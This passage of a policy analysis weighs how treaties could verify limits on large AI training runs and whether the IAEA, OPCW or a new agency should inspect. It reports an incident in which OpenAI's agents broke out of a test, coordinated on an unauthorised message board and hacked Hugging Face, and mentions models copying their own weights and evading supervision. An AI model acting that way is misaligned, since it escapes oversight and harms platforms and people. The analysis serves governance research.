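Other checks would use security features inside the chips, or devices that record the data passing between them. Inspectors could also interview staff, protect whistleblowers and use information from national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues say governments could begin with the methods that rely on people, though these might fail if only a few loyal employees knew about the violation. They expect that cheats could defeat the technical methods until researchers solve several problems. For instance, a developer could write a false training record that passes when inspectors repeat only part of the training, or a chip supplier could build a backdoor into the security features. Small violations could also fall within the meters' margin of error.

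Some proposals deal with these doubts by switching chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would require a data centre to shut down any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Koopmanschap and Barten's judgement that inspectors could control declared sites also relies on shutdown as a last resort. Shutdown would work technically, since an idle chip cannot train anything. But a government would be reluctant to close data centres that banks and hospitals depended on, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider legal or commercial obstacles.

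Companies will also worry about their secrets, because inspectors' computers can't repeat part of a training run without the weights, code and data that a competitor would most like to steal. The OPCW already limits what its instruments reveal at chemical plants for a similar reason. Baker and colleagues propose secure computers that would take in a model, run an agreed test and report little more than "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology. However, Baker and colleagues expect a skilled attacker could break into existing versions.

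Baker was more optimistic about the problem of secrecy in 2023, pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This is a good reason to think governments could reveal the locations of data centres. It is less reassuring about model weights, because a rival with access to the weights could copy them, whereas a rival who knows where a missile is still cannot copy the missile.

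### Finding a violation in time

If a training run takes 100 days, inspectors have to detect it and governments have to respond within that time. A chip register updated every 90 days would be too slow on its own. A developer with three times as many chips, about 87,000, could finish the same run in 33 days. The draft treaty therefore calls for continuous checks, which would also come closer to the IAEA's aim of detecting missing plutonium within a month.

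Once training ends, there may be very little time. Suppose the model has a trillion weights and each takes up two bytes, so the file contains 2 × 10¹² bytes. Over a connection that carries 10¹⁰ bits a second, with eight bits to a byte, copying it takes

2 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. Inspectors who arrived 24 hours after announcing a challenge inspection would be too late. The draft lets them search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, which would not stop someone from sending the file over the internet. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the parties might jointly monitor the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Such monitoring would need to be in place before the inspection, and the operator could encrypt the file or send it slowly among ordinary traffic.

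Copying is also the clearest difference between weights and nuclear material. Stealing plutonium leaves less of it in the container, while stealing a model can leave the original untouched. If governments discovered a violation late, they could still seize the chips and prevent more training, but they could not be sure of recovering every copy of the model. They would have some control over how the copies were used, because running a large model for many people takes a lot of chips, though a small group might need only a few.

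Governments may also disagree about the evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand closer monitoring, and finally call for a temporary halt at the data centre. This is fairer than an immediate penalty, but it takes time. About three months passed between the IAEA's request for a special inspection in North Korea and the Security Council's response, long enough for a 100-day training run to be nearly finished.

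The draft treaty would let a state act sooner on credible evidence, with sabotage or military force as a last resort. The threat might deter some violations, but it would also make the treaty much harder for governments to accept, since a state that misread the evidence could attack another state's data centre.

### Work for inspectors and work for AI specialists

With some training, IAEA inspectors could do much of the physical work. They could compare serial numbers with the register, choose random samples, fit seals and cameras, watch chips being moved, and check satellite images against declarations. OPCW inspectors could do most of these jobs too. Their experience of supervising the destruction of chemical weapons would help with the disposal of surplus chips, and they have long experience of inspecting private companies without revealing trade secrets.

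Inspecting chip factories would require engineers who understand how chips are made. Many chips on each silicon disc are faulty, and the proportion varies. If a factory made 2 million good chips and falsely reported 1 per cent of them as faulty, it could set aside 20,000 without leaving a gap in its accounts. An ordinary inspector could count the discs, but a specialist would have to judge whether the reported number of faulty chips was believable. Hardware experts would also have to check that nobody had altered the chips' security features.

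AI specialists would have to do most of the checks on how developers use the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes visits to AI developers in which inspectors interview staff, examine training records and possibly review code. The inspectors must recognise when an engineer's account does not match the code, or when a computing job described as customer service is really training a model. Repeating part of a training run and testing the finished model for dangerous abilities require the same expertise. An IAEA inspector could install a power meter, but would need help to decide whether its readings matched the declared work.

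The number of sites would be familiar to the IAEA. An estimate from 2023, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325, though it probably left some out and companies have built many more since. The Agency's inspectors already cover more than 1,300 places, but most of these need only occasional visits. Continuous checks would take far more people. To keep one inspector on duty day and night, an agency needs about five, each working 35 hours a week. For 500 data centres, that is

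500 × 5 = 2,500 inspectors,

as many people as the whole IAEA employs now. Cameras and automatic meters could greatly reduce the number, but only if the technical methods become reliable enough for governments to trust them.

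## An existing body or a new agency

Governments could give the job of counting AI chips or testing models to the IAEA or the OPCW, create a new agency for it, or divide it among several organisations. The best choice depends on the function, because a panel of scientists needs only experts and readers, while inspectors need a government's permission to enter a data centre.

### Four functions compared

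The OPCW's scientific advisers cover chemistry, and the BWC's planned mechanism would cover biology. For advice on wider AI risk, the UN already has the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the panel's 40 members warned in July that evidence about AI might reach governments too late for useful action. In September the panel published a brief on an incident two months earlier. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) says that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A new agency could hardly have reported much sooner, but one with a right to see company records could have checked the companies' own accounts of the incident.

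Sam Altman asked the Security Council in September for common standards for measuring what AI can do and how risky it is, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). According to the Bangladeshi news agency UNB, Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley, has suggested copying the International Civil Aviation Organization. That organisation's council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and each country applies them to its own airlines. International auditors check each national regulator rather than every aircraft. If a regulator performs badly, other countries can refuse to let that country's airlines land.

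The last step would work less well for AI, because anyone can download a published model without asking for permission. But with this method, an international body would not have to test every model. Organisations that already write technical rules could set the standards, and OPCW chemists could help decide which abilities make a chemistry model dangerous. Russell also prefers a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the details to later agreements, because fixed rules would soon be out of date.

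The IAEA inspects nuclear material and the OPCW inspects chemical plants, but neither has a mandate to inspect data centres. A new agency could have one from the start. Two governments could also inspect each other without an agency, as the United States and Russia did under the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons. Wasil and colleagues describe how a joint commission of diplomats, officers and technical experts settled disputes by consensus. The United States and China could inspect each other's largest data centres in the same way. But this arrangement depends on good relations. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. Other countries would also know only what the two governments chose to tell them.

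Existing bodies are weakest at responding to violations. The IAEA, for example, has to rely on the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. A new treaty could include its own penalty. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would deny AI chips to countries that did not join. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a milder version, which bars its members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. A chip ban would work only while the few countries that make the chips cooperated, and it would have little effect on a government that already had enough of them.

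| Function | Existing bodies | New agency | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific advice | The UN panel and the OPCW's advisers already work | Could add access to company records | Existing bodies |
| Standards | Technical bodies write rules; the OPCW knows chemistry | Could set common limits for all developers | A mix |
| Inspection | Good for nuclear and chemical sites, no mandate for data centres | Could have the mandate, but would have to recruit staff | Existing bodies for weapons, a new arrangement for AI |
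| Response to violations | Vetoes and limited penalties | Could restrict chips, if chip-making countries agreed | A new arrangement, with much doubt |

### The case for existing bodies

Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in July that finding agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". According to Stokel-Walker, she added, "We would never be able to build this again." She was speaking of the UN, but the same could be true of the IAEA and the OPCW. Governments still belong to these bodies, even if they could not agree to create them today.

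The IAEA and the OPCW already have wide membership, so neither would have to spend years persuading countries to join. But their members have agreed only to nuclear or chemical duties, and each member would have to accept new ones for AI. A new agency could start with few members. The IAEA's Statute needed 18 ratifications to take effect, including at least three from a list of five countries with advanced nuclear industries. Twenty countries with no large AI companies would not be enough for an AI agency, though they could agree on standards and reporting.

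Using the existing inspectors would save time on chip registers, seals and satellite images, but they could not judge what a model can do. A new agency could hire some of them, but that would weaken the body they left. It could also send its recruits to the IAEA in Vienna or the OPCW in The Hague for training, which would pass on the inspectors' experience without enlarging either organisation's mandate.

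Inspectors also need legal immunity. Without it, a government or company could sue them over a report, or a court could seize their files. IAEA and OPCW staff already have this protection, which would be important if they held a company's secrets. However, the IAEA's Statute grants immunities "necessary for the exercise of its functions", so an inspector in an AI laboratory might not have them unless members made AI one of those functions. A new treaty could give its inspectors immunity in a single article, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did. Companies would want a safeguard in return, because immunity also makes it harder to sue an inspector who leaks a secret. The OPCW, for example, has a special commission for disputes over confidentiality.

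Existing bodies would be faster than a new agency only for some tasks. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the IAEA's members agreed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents by September, without amending the Statute, and it took effect in October. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, has asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua. Governments could write such an agreement just as quickly, but the IAEA lacks the clear claim to AI that it had to nuclear accidents. The OPCW could receive reports of AI misuse in chemistry, but reports about runaway AI systems would have to go elsewhere.

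### The case against existing bodies

Voting rules could make the existing bodies hard to extend. A single government can block an OPCW amendment or a BWC declaration. No single government can veto an IAEA amendment, but ratification can stall, as it has for the Board amendment. A new agency's rules would also have to be negotiated, however, and the United States and China could demand vetoes.

A second worry is that quarrels over Iran, Syria and Ukraine would spread to AI, as they have already blocked agreement at BWC and OPCW review conferences. A new agency would have a separate agenda, so a dispute over Iranian uranium could not directly hold up a vote on chips, but its members would be the same governments. Russia and Western governments added the Novichok agents to the Schedules during a bitter dispute, so agreement is still possible in a shared forum.

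The IAEA and the OPCW are both short of money, and monitoring data centres around the clock would take a large staff. Supporters of using an existing body could propose a separate fund, like the one that pays for the IAEA's nuclear security work. A new agency would need the same money from the same finance ministries, plus a headquarters. But it would make the cost of AI inspections visible, so governments could not quietly pay for them by cutting nuclear inspections.

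The strongest argument against using the IAEA is that it could damage the nuclear safeguards the world already depends on. If the United States left the Agency over inspections of its AI companies, safeguards would lose about a quarter of their regular funding. Separate budgets for AI and nuclear work would not prevent this, because a country that withdraws from the IAEA leaves all of it. If a new AI agency failed, nuclear inspections could continue.

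The governing boards also reflect the wrong industries. The IAEA's Board favours countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the OPCW's rules normally reserve 16 of the 41 seats on its Executive Council for countries with large chemical industries. Neither allocates seats according to who makes AI chips or trains models. Some countries, such as the United States, China and France, are important in all three industries, so a suitable AI board would include many of the same members. A new agency would still have to decide which other countries deserved a seat, and the IAEA's members have argued over seats on its Board for seven decades.

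Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI processors but belongs to neither the IAEA nor the OPCW, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. The IAEA still inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under an agreement that also involves the United States. Any AI agency would need a similar arrangement to track chips from the factory, and China would have to tolerate it.

### How long the earlier bodies took

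| | Starting point | Text agreed | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | President Eisenhower's proposal, December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3 years and 8 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Working group in Geneva, 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | About 17 years |
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | Chernobyl, April 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months |

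The IAEA seems to have been set up quickly partly because the count starts with Eisenhower's speech in 1953. In 1946 the United States proposed putting the most dangerous nuclear activities under international ownership, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. By 1953 both countries had nuclear weapons, and Eisenhower proposed something much more limited, an agency that would share nuclear material for peaceful uses. The Soviet Union first insisted on a ban on nuclear weapons but later joined the talks without one. Accascina says that the two sides came to prefer seeing what the other was doing, even if it meant being seen themselves. A better explanation is that the agency let them supply reactors to other countries under some control while keeping their own weapons closed to inspection. The IAEA carried out its first inspection in 1962, more than eight years after Eisenhower's speech.

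Several things had to change before diplomats could finish the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union accepted inspections on its territory in 1987. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranians and Kurds made the danger plain, and the end of the Cold War reduced the value of large chemical stockpiles. In 1991 the United States dropped its demand to keep the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. Chemical companies helped design inspections that would protect their secrets. Ratification alone took more than four years, longer than it took to found the IAEA, and the United States ratified only four days before the Convention entered into force.

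Some of these conditions exist for AI. The heads of leading companies have asked for international rules, and the Hugging Face attack gave governments a common warning, although it was far less deadly than Chernobyl or Iraq's gas attacks. But chemical weapons were losing their military value when governments gave them up, whereas AI's value is rising. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that in September President Trump described AI as a race the United States must win.

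If the September 2026 call by 22 leaders for an AI institution led to an agency as quickly as the IAEA was set up, the new agency would open in about May 2030, or in 2043 at the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that Guterres wants an inclusive framework for managing AI risks within a year. Governments might agree on incident reporting in that time, as they did after Chernobyl, but inspections would probably take much longer.

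A new treaty can also stall. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not. Its preparatory commission has nevertheless built a worldwide network that detects nuclear explosions. An AI agency could begin the same way, with a small staff that developed tests and monitored chips remotely but could not demand entry to a data centre.

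### What governments want

The United States has repeatedly opposed an international AI regulator. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the Security Council in September 2025. He said much the same in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September 2026 he told the Council that each country's representatives should make its laws.

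President Trump has accepted looser arrangements. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that The Brussels Times describes as focused mainly on self-regulation. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, so no court can enforce it. An external auditor could still get companies used to opening their records, and a later inspectorate would need that access.

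A few days earlier, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue on AI. The Center on International Cooperation calls this deal narrow, but it includes the two countries that any inspectorate would need most. They could agree to warn each other about an escaped AI system without first agreeing on whose inspectors could enter a laboratory.

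China says it wants more than this. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for a consensus-based system of global governance with its own institutions as soon as possible, according to the Russian technology site CNews. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he also wants countries to promote open-source AI. Sharing models would help poorer countries, but nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. A consensus rule would let China block any inspection it disliked, so its support for global governance is not an offer to open its laboratories.

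Russia told the Council that governments should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue should work by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. In October the Russian analyst Vadim Kozyulin told Lenta.ru that anyone calling for a comprehensive ban has to explain how to verify it, which he considers practically impossible. He pointed to the secrecy of advanced work, the number of users and the many systems that can contain AI. His argument is strong against a ban on all dangerous AI but weaker against a limit on the largest training runs, because these need tens of thousands of chips in a few large buildings.

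*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), issued on 21 September by 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, is the broadest recent show of support for a new institution. It asks UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms" and explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds. That wording leaves room for an existing body, a new one or both. President Alexander Stubb of Finland prefers something like the IAEA within the UN, but told Politico he would keep other options open so that nobody rejected the idea merely because of its link to the UN (DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*).

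The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. France still wants governments to write international rules within the UN, while Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a single set of principles and standards, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The G20 includes the United States and China and has far fewer members to persuade than the UN, but it has no inspectors and most countries are not members.

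Some critics think looking for an institution wastes time. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws and threaten companies with fines in the billions. Most leading developers do business in one or both, so this could work sooner than a treaty. But it would not reassure other countries about AI that a government developed for itself.

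### Dividing the work

Governments could leave AI-enabled weapons risk to the three existing regimes and create another arrangement for wider AI risk. The OPCW would watch for chemicals designed with AI, the IAEA would continue to track nuclear material, and the BWC's members would work on biology. A new agency, or at first the United States and China, would deal with large training runs and systems that escape control. This division fits the existing mandates and does not put nuclear inspections at risk. It also suits the three kinds of agreement that Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council. The BWC already provides much of the basis for his ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, while his proposals on verification and incident reporting need a separate arrangement.

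The weakness is that the same models pose both risks. A general model that can plan the production of a nerve agent may also be able to break into computers and copy its own weights. If the new agency tests such a model and gets a detailed answer about an unfamiliar chemical, its AI specialists may not know whether the answer is right, while the OPCW's chemists, who could judge it, have no right to test the model. If the two organisations test it separately, the company has to protect its secrets from two sets of inspectors and may get conflicting advice. The chemists might want the company to remove certain knowledge and then release the model, while the AI specialists might object to any release because the model evades supervision.

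The inspections in Iraq are a partial precedent for using an existing body alongside a new one. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave nuclear inspections to the IAEA and created a Special Commission for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The Commission supplied aircraft and helped to choose sites for both organisations. They sometimes clashed over who was in charge, but they found and destroyed much of Iraq's weapons programmes. Their task was easier to divide than AI inspections would be, because a uranium plant and a nerve agent plant are separate places, while a single AI model cannot be split between two inspectorates.

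A joint testing team could solve part of the problem. The new agency would run each test once, on a secure computer, with chemists on loan from the OPCW and nuclear specialists from the IAEA. It could alert both organisations before a company released a dangerous model. Biometric Update describes a similar idea from Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University. He argues that a capable model changes the threat as soon as a company releases it, before anyone commits a crime, and wants companies to notify a regulator confidentially when a model has serious cyber capabilities. The same notice could also cover a model's knowledge of weapons.

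Biology would remain the hardest part because the BWC has no biologists to lend to the testing team and its small support unit could not investigate a warning. Either the new agency would have to hire its own biologists, or the BWC's members would have to create the organisation they failed to agree on in 2001.
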